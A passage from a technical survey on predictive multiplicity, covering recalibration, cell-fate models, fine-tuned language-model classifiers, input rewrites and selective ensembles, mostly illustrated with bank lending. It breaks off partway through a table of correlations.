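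In the credit data, Cavus found that recalibration consistently reduced disagreement where the original models were badly calibrated. Where they were already well calibrated, it could increase both disagreement and calibration error, especially with isotonic regression. That method can fit the noise in a small sample more closely than a smooth curve can. Cavus calls this increase the over-calibration paradox and suggests that it occurs only when initial calibration is good and there is too little held-out data. The smallest dataset left only 200 records for recalibration.

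Recalibration still reduced disagreement on average. In an earlier version of the study, the two most effective methods lowered average disagreement about people in the rarer class from about 14% to below 10%. Some of this improvement may have come from models predicting the common outcome for nearly everyone, which makes them agree but makes their decisions less useful. In the most unbalanced dataset, only about 5% of people belonged to the rarer class, so a calibrated model may give very few people a probability above 0.5.

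Cavus warns that someone could exploit these effects by trying several recalibration methods and keeping the one that gives a chosen applicant the desired decision. Overall performance would barely change, so an audit might not detect the manipulation.

Recalibration also changes which cases have small margins. Suppose it raises one applicant's probability from 0.30 to 0.50 and another's from 0.60 to 0.80. The applicants stay in the same order by probability, but the first applicant's margin falls from 0.40 to 0, while the second's rises from 0.20 to 0.60. A bank that recalibrates its model therefore needs to recheck any margin threshold it uses.

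### Confident cells and stable cells

*Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (Bhupatiraju, 2026) found that high confidence was associated with less stability. The study used software that estimates from a developing cell's gene activity which of two mature states it will reach. The data came from 6,000 immune cells in the spinal cords of mice, most of them injured.

Nobody knew these cells' true fates, so Bhupatiraju couldn't select models by accuracy and instead tested them on genes kept out of the fitting. A good model should order the cells by development so that the activity of those genes changes smoothly from earlier to later cells. Bhupatiraju accepted 25 versions of one algorithm that didn't do detectably worse on this test than a reference version. One differed from the reference only in its random seed, and the others had different settings.

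Bhupatiraju certified a cell as stable if every version predicted the same fate for it. Cells counted as confident if they were in the quarter for which the reference version's predictions had the highest confidence.

| | Certified | Not certified | Share not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident cells | 1,299 | 201 | 13.4% |
| Other cells | 4,466 | 34 | 0.8% |

Confident cells were about 18 times as likely as the others to change fate in at least one version. Of the 235 cells that weren't certified, 86% were in the confident group. Reviewing only the least confident cells would have missed most of the unstable ones.

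The balance between the mean gap and its spread can explain both kinds of exception. The 201 confident but uncertified cells resemble applicant D, whose average gap was large but whose spread was even larger. The 4,466 certified cells without high confidence resemble applicant E, whose gap was small but hardly varied. Bhupatiraju notes that a cell with a confidence of 0.60 can keep the same fate in every version while one with a confidence of 0.95 changes.

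The settings had a large effect on confidence. In one accepted version, 2.5% of cells had a margin above 0.5, and in another, all of them did. Within each version, most cells had similar margins. The differences between cells were small compared with the differences between versions, so being in the top quarter was a poor guide to how far a cell was from the boundary.

The acceptance test couldn't limit this variation because it scored the order of the cells, not their predicted fates. Eleven versions had exactly the same test score as the reference, yet the probability of a cell's fate differed by up to 0.71 between them.

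This explains why confidence was a poor guide, but not why instability was concentrated among the confident cells. The unstable cells lay mostly at the edges of the main cell populations and were most common one day after injury, when 10.4% of cells changed fate in some version. Different versions also tended to change the fates of the same cells. One version alone changed the fates of 218 cells, but leaving out any single version changed the total by at most about 30.

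The problem with confidence may be specific to these data. In a second dataset, of 2,730 developing blood cells, the versions assigned different fates to a similar share of cells (3.9%), but their typical confidence differed less than twofold.

Confidence did much better at finding errors in simulated cells, whose true fates were known. The reference version's margin identified wrongly assigned cells with an AUROC of 0.965. Bhupatiraju had hoped to improve on this by using each cell's lowest margin across all accepted versions, but that scored only 0.682. The lowest margin depends entirely on the version that disagrees most, and when the versions are varied, it reflects that version more than the cell. The median margin scored 0.973, which was not significantly better than the reference version alone.

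### The tolerance and the choice of models

The amount of ambiguity reported depends heavily on how researchers search for competing models. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) used two fast searches on COMPAS with the same tolerance. One looked for models that differed from the best one on many cases at once, and the other tried to reverse the prediction for one case at a time. Marx and colleagues compared their exact search with 1,100 logistic regressions trained with different penalties.

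| Data | Models compared | Cases on which some models conflict |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (Marx and colleagues) | 1,100 penalized logistic regressions | 10% |
| COMPAS (Marx and colleagues) | Exact search of all linear classifiers | 44% |
| COMPAS (Ali and colleagues) | Search for many differences at once | 12% |
| COMPAS (Ali and colleagues) | Search one case at a time | 50% |
| Spinal cord cells (Bhupatiraju) | 24 versions of one algorithm | 3.8% |
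| Spinal cord cells (Bhupatiraju) | 12 versions of a second algorithm | 20.0% |
| Spinal cord cells (Bhupatiraju) | 24 versions drawn from both algorithms | 17.3% |

On each dataset, the tolerance or acceptance level was the same for every row, so the differences come from the models and the search. In Bhupatiraju's study, 12 versions of one algorithm produced about five times as many conflicts as 24 versions of another. Changing two settings at a time instead of one raised the first algorithm's conflict rate from 3.8% to 52.6%. The search matters for neural networks too, as Hsu and Calmon found more variation when they adjusted a trained network's weights to raise the score of each class in turn than when they trained 100 networks with different seeds.

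The tolerance also matters, though its effect varies. When Ali and colleagues raised it from 3 to 9 percentage points of accuracy on artificial data, ambiguity rose from 28% to 56% in the exact search that tried to reverse one case at a time, and from 16% to 24% in the exact search for many differences at once. Bhupatiraju varied the significance level of the acceptance test from 0.001 to 0.5, and the set of accepted versions didn't change.

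The measure of performance can matter as much as the tolerance. On a dataset where the best model's AUROC was 0.995, Cavus's limit of 5% admitted models with AUROCs as low as 0.945. The best model misranked about 0.5% of pairs of people with different outcomes, while a model at the limit would misrank about 5.5%, or 11 times as many. Two such models may disagree simply because one is worse. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also found that ambiguity and discrepancy changed considerably depending on whether they selected models by loss, AUROC or calibration.

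The location of the ambiguous cases can be more stable than their number. Ali and colleagues built artificial data from two large clusters and four small ones, then flipped up to 20% of the labels at random. The models disagreed in much the same places at every noise level, mainly around the small clusters. Flipping 20% of the labels would lower a calibrated probability of 0.95 in a large cluster to 0.77, and its margin from 0.90 to 0.54. Noisy labels can therefore shrink margins without creating new disagreements between models.

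Adding more models of the same kind doesn't test an assumption they all share. Both of Bhupatiraju's algorithms force every cell towards a final state, even when development doesn't branch. The versions agreed on the fates of about 97% of cells in simulations without real branches, compared with 55% to 59% in simulations with them.

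## Experiments with language models used as classifiers

A bank with only a few hundred past loans might fine-tune a language model instead of training a classifier from scratch, because the language model has already learned a good deal from ordinary text. The bank writes each record out in sentences, such as "The income is 40,000", and trains the model to answer "approve" or "refuse". In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) found that retrained versions often disagree even though they all start from the same pretrained model, and that a high probability for one version's answer doesn't guarantee that the others will agree.

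### Repeated fine-tuning on the same tables

Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned T0, an open language model, on six datasets covering topics such as income, credit risk, heart disease and the condition of cars, using 64, 128 or 512 labelled rows from each. They repeated each setup 40 times with different seeds and counted models as equally good if their error rates were within two percentage points of a reference model's. Their main fine-tuning method leaves T0's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, so the 40 models share most of their weights.

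Average churn was still between 2% and 11%. The share of rows on which at least two of the 40 models conflicted ranged from 6% to 29%. More training rows didn't reliably lower this share. Going from 64 rows to 512 reduced it from 19% to 8% for cars but raised it from 6% to 18% for heart disease.

To look for a cause, Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model several times on artificial data with two features, so they could map each model's decisions. Small networks usually divide such a map into smooth regions, but the language models' maps had stray patches of the other class, some deep inside regions where the model should have been confident. The patches moved unpredictably when the seed changed. A point can therefore be outside every patch and have a large margin in one model, but fall inside a patch in the next.

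### A score based on nearby inputs

Hamman and colleagues propose a score called local stability, which needs only one fine-tuned model. The bank starts with the applicant's embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts the text. It adds small random changes to get k nearby points, runs the model on each one and averages the probabilities of the class that the model originally chose. It then subtracts the average difference between those probabilities and the original one:

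S = (1/k) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/k) Σ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|.

Here x is the original embedding, the xᵢ are the nearby points and f is the probability of the chosen class.

Suppose the model gives applicant J a 0.90 probability of repaying, and gives four nearby points 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60. Their average is 0.80 and their average difference from 0.90 is 0.125, so S is 0.80 − 0.125 = 0.675. Applicant K gets a lower probability, 0.80, but the nearby points get 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.78, so S is 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79. K's decision therefore looks safer by local stability, even though the model is more confident about J.

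S simplifies to the original point's probability, f(x), minus twice the average drop in probability at nearby points, with rises counted as zero, so it can never exceed f(x). This is because a nearby point with a higher probability than the original adds f(x) to the average, and one with a lower probability adds f(x) minus twice the drop.

Hamman and colleagues calculated S from one model, using 30 nearby points, and compared it with the disagreement among all 40 models. The table gives the absolute value of the rank correlation between each score and the share of model pairs that disagreed about a row.

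| Dataset | Probability, 64 rows | Stability, 64 rows | Probability, 128 rows | Stability, 128 rows | Probability, 512 rows | Stability, 512 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| German Credit | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Bank (term deposits) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
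| Heart | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Car | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

Local stability did better than the probability in 14 of the 18 comparisons, with a median correlation of about 0.88 compared with 0.64. The probability was sometimes an excellent guide and sometimes almost useless, even on the same dataset, so a bank couldn't assume that its model's confidence would be informative. With a second language model, FLAN-T5, local stability did better in all 12 comparisons, and the probability's correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.76. Some of those figures may be copying errors, because the stability results for two datasets are identical on all four measures of disagreement.

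The new score takes longer to compute than a probability but far less time than retraining. On the Adult data, scoring the whole test set took 19 minutes, compared with half a minute for reading off the probabilities and 456 minutes for fine-tuning 100 models. How well the score works also depends on the distance to the nearby points. On the Diabetes data with 128 rows, the correlation was 0.95 at the distance Hamman and colleagues chose and 0.33 at ten times that distance.

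The sizes of these correlations are hard to reconcile with other results in the study. With 128 rows of Adult data, the models conflicted on only 10% of cases. The other 90% tie for the lowest disagreement, so a score that gives every case a different value can't have a rank correlation with disagreement above about 0.52. The study reports 0.62 and 0.96. Many of the scores may have been tied too, or the correlations may have been calculated on only some of the cases. On the Diabetes data with 128 rows, replacing one model with another changes up to 17% of decisions, yet only 13% of cases have any conflict. The two figures can't both be right for the same models and cases.

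The comparison with the probability may also be unfair. In a test on about 100,000 hospital records, Hamman and colleagues trained one model and split the test cases by whether the probability and the stability score S were each at least 0.75. They concluded that confidence alone isn't enough, because 20% of cases had a high probability but low stability. But they also put 22% of cases in a group with low probability and high stability, which should be empty because S can't exceed the probability of the same class.

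One possible explanation is that S referred to the chosen class, while the probability referred to a fixed class, such as "readmitted". A patient with a 0.05 probability of readmission would then count as a low-probability case, even though the model predicts "not readmitted" with a margin of 0.90. If the correlations in the table also used a fixed class, they understate how well the margin would predict agreement. The hospital test doesn't show which predictions would change, because Hamman and colleagues didn't retrain that model.

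### What high local stability guarantees

Hamman and colleagues also prove a guarantee about f̄(x), the average probability that the fine-tuned models give to the class. They assume that the models vary around this average without bias. They also assume that, in the neighbourhood of the input, each model's output differs from the average by at most α on average, and its slope by at most t. Finally, they limit how sharply the models can curve, with a constant L. If the nearby points lie within a distance σ of the input, then

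P(f̄(x) ≥ S − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε²/32)

for any ε greater than 2(α + tσ) plus a term of order Lσ². In words, when S is high, the average model probably gives the class a high probability too.

The formula is useful only when there are many nearby points. Suppose S is 0.8 and the bank wants to be sure that the average is at least 0.5, so ε is 0.3. With 30 points, as in the experiments, the formula guarantees this with a probability of only 8%. Raising that probability to 95% would take more than 1,000 points. The bank also can't check whether ε is large enough, because it doesn't know α, t or L.

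Even with enough points, the guarantee covers the average of all the models, but the bank will use only one. If the average is 0.6, some models may still refuse the applicant. A limit on how far each model can differ from the average would be more useful. If every model's probability for an applicant were within 0.05 of the average, two models could differ by at most 0.10. By the margin bound, every model would then make the same two-class decision whenever the margin was above 0.20, and the bank could rely on the margin without calculating S.

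### Scoring the wrong class

Banerjee and colleagues object that a score tied to one class can rate a stable decision as unstable. Suppose every fine-tuned model gives "approve" a probability of 0.05 for the applicant and all the nearby points, so every model refuses. The score is 0.05 for "approve" and 0.95 for "refuse", although the decision is the same.

Some inputs on which the retrained BERT models almost never disagreed had scores near 0, and others had scores near 1. The score tracked disagreement moderately well when the task was to recognize paraphrases, but much less well when it was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

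Scores near 0 for stable two-class decisions suggest that these tests always scored the same class, regardless of which one the model chose. Scoring the chosen class, as Hamman and colleagues describe, removes most of this problem. Banerjee and colleagues object to that too, because the chosen class can change from one model to the next, and the scores then estimate different quantities. Their own ensemble score starts from the gap between the probability and one half, which is the same for both classes.

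### The same model with a rewritten input

Margins predict flips much better in experiments that keep the model fixed and change the input. A flip in these experiments is a change in one model's answer, so it doesn't show whether another model would agree. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) rewrote tables without removing any information the model needed, for example by reordering the columns or turning a row of numbers into a list or a set of sentences.

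The experiments used three ordinary language models and four typed decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The models classified 3,481 rows from ten datasets, checked claims about tables and looked for anomalies in data.

In the row classification task, between 32% and 40% of each decision model's answers changed under at least one of six table rewrites. Accuracy changed much less, because the answers that changed had been right about as often as wrong. The table splits each model's answers into quarters by confidence and gives the percentage of each quarter that changed at least once. For the last three models, which write text, confidence is the share of ten repeated answers that matched the original.

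| Model | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 78.0% | 41.6% | 14.7% | 0.9% |
| Clef | 77.5% | 37.2% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| Kev-27B | 76.7% | 40.0% | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 80.9% | 52.3% | 23.2% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.0% | 44.6% | 19.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 88.7% | 41.5% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.2% | 27.1% | 23.0% | 26.8% |

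For the four decision models, confidence separated the most stable answers from the rest very well. The least confident quarter of answers contained 51% to 61% of all those that changed. Across the three tasks, low confidence predicted changes with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. GPT-6 Luna's results are partly noise, because 13% of its row classifications changed when Zhang and colleagues resent the identical request.

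They also asked the three ordinary language models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Stated confidence was a much weaker predictor, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.72. When Qwen3.8-27B checked claims, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, while the probability it gave to the first token of its answer had an AUROC of 0.86.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the assumption that each rewrite adds a small random shift to the logit margin, with nearly the same distribution for every input. They sorted the decision models' answers into tenths by logit margin and found that the predicted flip rates matched the observed ones. To make such a forecast, a bank would first have to rewrite some inputs to learn how large the shifts are.

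The bank could use low confidence to decide which cases to ask the model about again. Three of the decision models classified rows more accurately when Zhang and colleagues combined answers from five table formats. Asking again about only the quarter of rows with the lowest confidence produced 79% to 89% of this improvement. But most of the improvement came from moving away from the original format, which was the worst for these models, so a bank that already used a good format would gain less.

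Low confidence was a poorer guide to errors than to flips. On row classification, Jev's confidence predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.87 but errors with only 0.59. Stable errors, which are wrong answers that no table rewrite changed, made up 11% to 23% of the decision models' answers on row classification and anomaly detection, and 4% to 7% on claim checking. On row classification, Jev's confidence averaged 0.78 for stable errors, 0.79 for stable correct answers, and below 0.60 for answers that changed.

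### Option order and spelling

Some changes that look trivial have large effects. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the possible answers, GPT-6 Luna Decisions changed 23% of its row classifications, nearly all of them to the answer now listed first. Even among answers with a probability of at least 0.8, 14% changed. With two options, a flip from 0.8 requires the logit margin to shift by at least 1.39, so a threshold based on small shifts would miss it.

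Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested the effect of option order on a larger scale. They gave twelve models about 58,000 questions from a benchmark on social stereotypes, each with three answers, and then repeated the questions with the first two answers swapped. Depending on the model and the topic, between 0% and 72.6% of choices changed. One model, Von, never changed its choice on these questions because its design ignores the order of the options.

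Eight of the tested configurations gave a confidence figure. In 79 of 82 comparisons across these questions and two other sets, answers that changed had lower average confidence than answers that didn't. The models don't all calculate confidence in the same way, so the figures can only be compared within each model.

Despite the difference in averages, a model can change its answer even when its margin is large. On one question about two groups of people, the model Laya gave the first group a probability of 0.83 and the second 0.14, a margin of about 0.68. After the swap, it chose the second group, which was now the first answer, with a probability of 0.84. Both choices were wrong because the context didn't contain enough information to choose either group.

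Mozo Quesada and colleagues also changed the order in which the models processed the questions, and therefore which questions were batched together. This should affect the answers only through tiny differences in rounding. Among the models they tested this way that had confidence figures, none of the 454,372 answers with a confidence of at least 0.7 changed. Nimble-9B changed 1.2% of its less confident answers, Clef changed 0.2% and the others changed none.

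Spelling can also change a model's answers. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a lightly edited and a more heavily edited version of each of 4,200 French questions by removing apostrophes or accents, or adding typing errors. On the test questions, the heavier edits lowered the accuracy of six language models by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. In one arithmetic question, removing a few accents changed the probability Qwen3-14B gave to the right answer, and removing one more changed its answer.

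Larger models lost less accuracy under the heavier edits, but Yu and colleagues found that the average effect on these models' probabilities wasn't consistently smaller. A bank that checked only accuracy could therefore miss changes in its classifier's margins, including some that bring decisions closer to flipping.

### Why the kind of change matters

Margins rank decisions well when the spread is about the same for every case, as seems true of Zhang and colleagues' table rewrites. The shifts there were also small, so the decisions that changed mostly had small margins. The patches in Hamman and colleagues' maps suggest that separate fine-tuning runs can shift the outputs for some inputs much more than for others.

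The table compares the two situations for two invented applicants, using the normal model from earlier. When the bank rewrites the inputs, the shift has a spread of 1 for everyone. When it fine-tunes again, the spread is 0.3 for the first applicant and 3 for the second.

| Logit margin | Chance of a flip after a rewrite | Chance of a flip after fine-tuning again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.9% |
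| 3 | 0.1% | 24% |

The applicant with the smaller margin is far more likely to get a different decision after a rewrite, but the applicant with the larger margin is far more likely to get one after the model is fine-tuned again. The bank sees the same two margins either way, so it can't tell from them which applicant's decision is more likely to change.

Rewriting an input also differs from fine-tuning again because the bank keeps the same model, and the new score is a shift from the one that model already gave. Fine-tuning again starts from the pretrained model rather than the old score, so the fine-tuning figures in the table use the formula for a forecast from one model.

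A developer can make a model cheaper to run by compressing it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. Because the compressed copy starts from the finished weights, its scores may stay closer to the original's than those of a newly fine-tuned model would. The margin should predict flips well if compression shifts all scores by similar amounts, but it could fail, as it can after fine-tuning, if compression affects some inputs much more than others. Before switching, the bank can test this by running both copies on recent applications and comparing the flip rates at different margins, which doesn't require knowing who repaid.

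## Whether an ensemble's margin predicts agreement between ensembles

A bank that has trained several versions of its model can combine them into an ensemble and rely on the ensemble's margin instead of a single model's. A second ensemble would still make slightly different decisions, so the bank needs to know whether a large margin in the first means that the second would agree. That depends on how the ensemble combines its models and on whether the second ensemble is trained on the same records.

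### Votes and averages

An ensemble that counts votes has a vote margin, which is the leading class's share of the votes minus the runner-up's. An ensemble that averages probabilities has the ordinary margin, calculated from the averaged probabilities. Here are three invented applicants, each assessed by five models.

| Applicant | Probabilities of "approve" | Votes for and against | Vote margin | Average probability | Margin of the average |
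|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.10, 0.10 | 3–2 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| V | 0.52, 0.52, 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 | 5–0 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| W | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.40, 0.36 | 3–2 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Majority voting approves U, but averaging rejects it. Three of the five models score U slightly above one half, which is enough to win the vote, but the other two score it so low that the average falls below one half.

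V has the smallest averaged margin but looks the most stable, because all five models give it the same probability. With five models, the bank can estimate the spread of the probabilities as well as the gap. W's five probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so their average has a standard error of about 0.15. The formula for a forecast from one observed gap then gives a chance of roughly 12% that a second averaging ensemble refuses W. If the ensembles vote instead, and 60% of all possible models would approve W, a second group of five would refuse W 32% of the time.

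### What averaging removes

Suppose an applicant's score gap varies for two independent reasons: the records the bank happened to collect, and the random choices made in training. Call the two standard deviations d and r. One model's gap then has variance d² + r². If the bank trains M models on the same records with different seeds and averages their gaps, the variance is

d² + r²/M.

Averaging reduces only the second term, because all M models learn from the same records and share whatever is unusual about them. (Most ensembles average probabilities instead of raw gaps, which changes the numbers but not this limit.)

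If the mean gap is 0.5, the data spread 0.8 and the seed spread 0.6, a single model has a total spread of 1 and refuses the applicant with probability Φ(−0.5), or 31%. An ensemble of 25 models has a spread of √(0.64 + 0.36/25), or 0.81, and refuses the applicant with probability 27%. The table compares these probabilities with those for retraining on the same records, assuming the records are typical and give a mean gap of 0.5.

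| Models in the ensemble | Chance of refusal, new seeds only | Chance of refusal, new records and new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 31% |
| 5 | 3% | 28% |
| 25 | less than 0.01% | 27% |
| No limit | 0% | 27% |

Two 25-model ensembles trained on different years' records would disagree about this applicant 39% of the time, compared with 43% for two single models. The bank would miss this if it tested its ensemble only by changing seeds, because the decision would almost never change.

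The two kinds of retraining also require very different thresholds. Suppose the bank sees only one ensemble's gap and wants at most a 5% chance that the next ensemble decides differently. If only the seeds change, the gap must be at least 1.4 for a single model but only 0.28 for an ensemble of 25. If the records change too, it must be at least 2.3 for a single model and 1.9 for the ensemble. A bank that chose 0.28 after testing only new seeds would therefore have a threshold about a seventh as large as it needs for retraining on new records.

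Averaging over seeds helps most where seeds cause much of the variation. Seeds caused only 8% of the variance in Miller and Blume's smaller sample, so even an unlimited ensemble would have cut the spread by just 4%, which fits the inconsistent gains that Prastalo and Jablonka found. Averaging 25 models would also divide the variance from the data by 25 if each model were trained on its own independent set of records, but few banks have enough records for that.

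### Abstaining when the vote is close

A small vote margin may be due to chance. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2022) proposes an ensemble that abstains in such cases. It counts the votes for the two leading classes and computes the probability of a lead at least that large, in either direction, if each vote were a fair coin toss. The ensemble returns the leading class if this probability is at or below a chosen level α, and abstains otherwise.

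With 20 votes and α at 5%, a 15–5 split passes, because fair coins would produce a split at least that uneven 4.1% of the time. A 14–6 split fails, because the corresponding probability is 11.5%. Smaller margins can pass in larger ensembles.

| Votes | Fewest the leader needs | Vote margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 61 | 0.22 |

Five votes are never enough, since fair coins come up unanimous one time in 16, or 6.25%.

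Suppose the bank could repeat the training process without limit and record the class it chose most often for each input. The guarantee is that, for any input, a selective ensemble has at most an α probability of answering with a different class. Black and colleagues also prove that two selective ensembles fail to give the same answer on at most 2(α + β) of cases, where β is a limit on the abstention rate. If α is 5% and β is 3%, the limit on disagreement is 16%.

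It is much rarer than this for one ensemble to approve an applicant and another to refuse. Suppose half of all possible models would approve an applicant and half would refuse. An ensemble of 20 would approve with probability 2.1%, refuse with probability 2.1% and otherwise abstain. The chance that one of two ensembles approves and the other refuses is then 2 × 0.021², or less than one in 1,000, and it is smaller for applicants on whom the models are split less evenly.

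To test the method, Black and colleagues trained 500 models on each of seven datasets, changing only the seed. They compared 24 models, or 24 ensembles, at a time and counted the cases where any two predicted different classes.

| Dataset | Cases on which some single models disagreed | Abstention rate, 10 models | Abstention rate, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
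| Warfarin (drug dosing) | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Adult | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Colon | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

Selective ensembles of 10, 15 or 20 models never contradicted each other on any dataset. Ensembles of five didn't either, but only because they always abstained.

If an abstention counts as an error, the 20-model ensembles were 66.4% accurate on German Credit, compared with 73.0% for a single model. But their accuracy on the cases they answered works out to about 80%, so the close votes included a disproportionate share of the errors. On Adult, the ensembles were 85.0% accurate on the cases they answered, compared with 84.2% for a single model.

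The method also moves some of the instability to whether an ensemble abstains. If 75% of all possible models would approve an applicant, an ensemble of 20 reaches the required 15 votes about 62% of the time. Two ensembles would almost never contradict each other about this applicant, but 47% of the time one would approve and the other would abstain. Whether the applicant gets an automatic approval or waits for a loan officer still depends partly on chance.

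In a second test, each model's training data lacked one example. Among 24 single models, this change alone caused disagreement on 26% of German Credit cases and on 3% to 6% of cases in the other datasets. Selective ensembles of ten or more models again never contradicted each other. But dropping one record is a far smaller change than collecting another year of records. The guarantee covers only the kinds of variation present among the ensemble's own members, so if all 20 models learn from the same records, a lopsided vote is evidence only about how the prediction varies with the random seed.

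Models that agree on a decision can still disagree on the reasons for it. Black and colleagues prove that two networks can make the same decision on every input and yet, except very close to the decision boundary, respond in completely different ways to small changes in the input. On German Credit, two models of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most influential features for a decision. A bank that tells applicants why it refused them could therefore give different reasons after retraining, even if every vote was unanimous.

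### Adding a check on nearby inputs

For an ensemble of M models and S nearby points, the score that Banerjee and colleagues propose is

c = |f̄(x) − ½| − (1/MS) Σ Σ |fₖ(x) − fₖ(vⱼ)|.

Here f̄(x) is the average probability of one class, fₖ is the probability from model k, and the vⱼ are random points at a fixed small distance σ from the input's embedding. The highest possible score is 0.5.

Suppose three models give an applicant probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and these change by an average of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11 at the nearby points. The average probability is 0.80, which is 0.30 above one half. Subtracting the average change of 0.06 gives a score of 0.24. This second term penalizes sensitivity using each model's own changes, so if one model's probability rises by 0.10 at a nearby point and another's falls by 0.10, the score drops even though the ensemble's average stays the same.

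Banerjee and colleagues prove that a small ensemble's score approaches the score of an ideal ensemble containing every model in the Rashomon set. If the ideal score is at least β, the small ensemble's score is at least β − ε₁ with probability no lower than

1 − 2exp(−Mε₁²/8ε₂²) − 2exp(−Sε₁²/8η²σ²) − 2exp(−Mε₁²/8η²σ²).

The proof assumes that the models are independent draws from the same training process. It also assumes that every model's probability for this input is within ε₂ of the average over all models, and that moving the input to a nearby point changes each model's output by at most η times the distance moved.

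If ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.1, ησ is 0.05, and there are 100 nearby points, the guarantee holds with a probability of 41% for ten models and 95% for 30. Banerjee and colleagues call the bound conservative and don't use it to choose their settings.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about ε₂. If the bank knew a limit on ε₂, it could rely on a large enough margin alone, as with Hamman and colleagues' score. But the bank doesn't know ε₂ for a given applicant, and applicants with a large ε₂ are the ones most likely to be misjudged.

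### How well small ensembles match a large one

The experiments used language models fine-tuned for two-class tasks. BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, classified film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2, with about 67,000 training examples) and sentence pairs as having the same meaning or not (MRPC, with about 3,700). T0 classified records from the Adult and Bank datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, Banerjee and colleagues drew 500 random ensembles of each size from 100 reseeded models and compared them with the ensemble of all 100.

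Decisions with scores below a threshold went to a human reviewer. Banerjee and colleagues set the threshold by balancing the number of reviews against missed errors, allowing a review rate up to 15 percentage points above the ensemble's error rate. They used a threshold 0.01 lower for the small ensembles. These results are for BERT on MRPC, as percentages of all test cases, and were calculated by adding up the outcomes listed in their paper.

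| Models | Different class from the full ensemble | Different class and no review | Correct decisions reviewed | Wrong decisions not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 1.1% | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 19.5% | 2.9% |
| 30 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 2.7% |
| 100 | – | – | 25.3% | 1.7% |

The second and third columns give the most direct evidence on whether ensembles agree. A single model chose a different class from the full ensemble on 7.3% of cases, and its score flagged about 85% of those. With three or more models, nearly every disagreement was flagged. The other combinations with figures showed the same pattern. Single models differed from the full ensemble on 3.8% to 7.3% of cases, and unflagged disagreements made up 0.3% to 2.1% of all cases. Ensembles of ten differed from it on 0.6% to 2.6% of cases,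 with almost no unflagged disagreements.

This test is easier than comparing two separately trained ensembles. The full ensemble is a fixed target that includes the small ensemble's members, and averaging 100 models removes most of its random variation. The gap between two separate ensembles, each the size of the small one, would typically be at least 1.4 times as large. All the models also shared one training set, so the results don't measure how often decisions would change with new training data.

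Larger ensembles missed fewer errors partly because they sent more cases to review. In the MRPC test, one model sent 20.7% of cases and three models sent 29.5%. A single model with a stricter threshold would also have missed fewer errors, so a fair comparison would use the same number of reviews for both. Some of the remaining difference between 30 models and 100 probably comes from the slightly lower threshold, because the full ensemble sent many cases to review that the smaller one did not, and the reverse happened in very few cases.

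Here are the other four combinations.

| Task and model | Wrong, not reviewed: 1 model | 10 models | 100 models | Correct, reviewed: 1 model | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 3.2% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 10.3% | 14.0% | 18.2% |
| MRPC, RoBERTa | 6.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 15.1% | 19.6% |
| Bank, T0 | 10.2% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% | 22.7% |
| Adult, T0 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 15.3% | 17.7% | 23.0% |

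Even with the full ensembles, between 12% and 30% of errors went unreviewed. On Bank, for example, the full ensemble was wrong about 18.6% of customers, and 5.4% of all customers got a wrong decision with no review because their scores, averaged over 100 models, were above the confidence threshold.

### Is the margin enough?

Banerjee and colleagues compared several scores with the share of pairs among all 100 models that disagreed about each case. The table gives the absolute rank correlation with this share for the ensemble's margin alone and for the full score.

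| Task and model | Margin, 1 model | Full score, 1 model | Margin, 10 models | Full score, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
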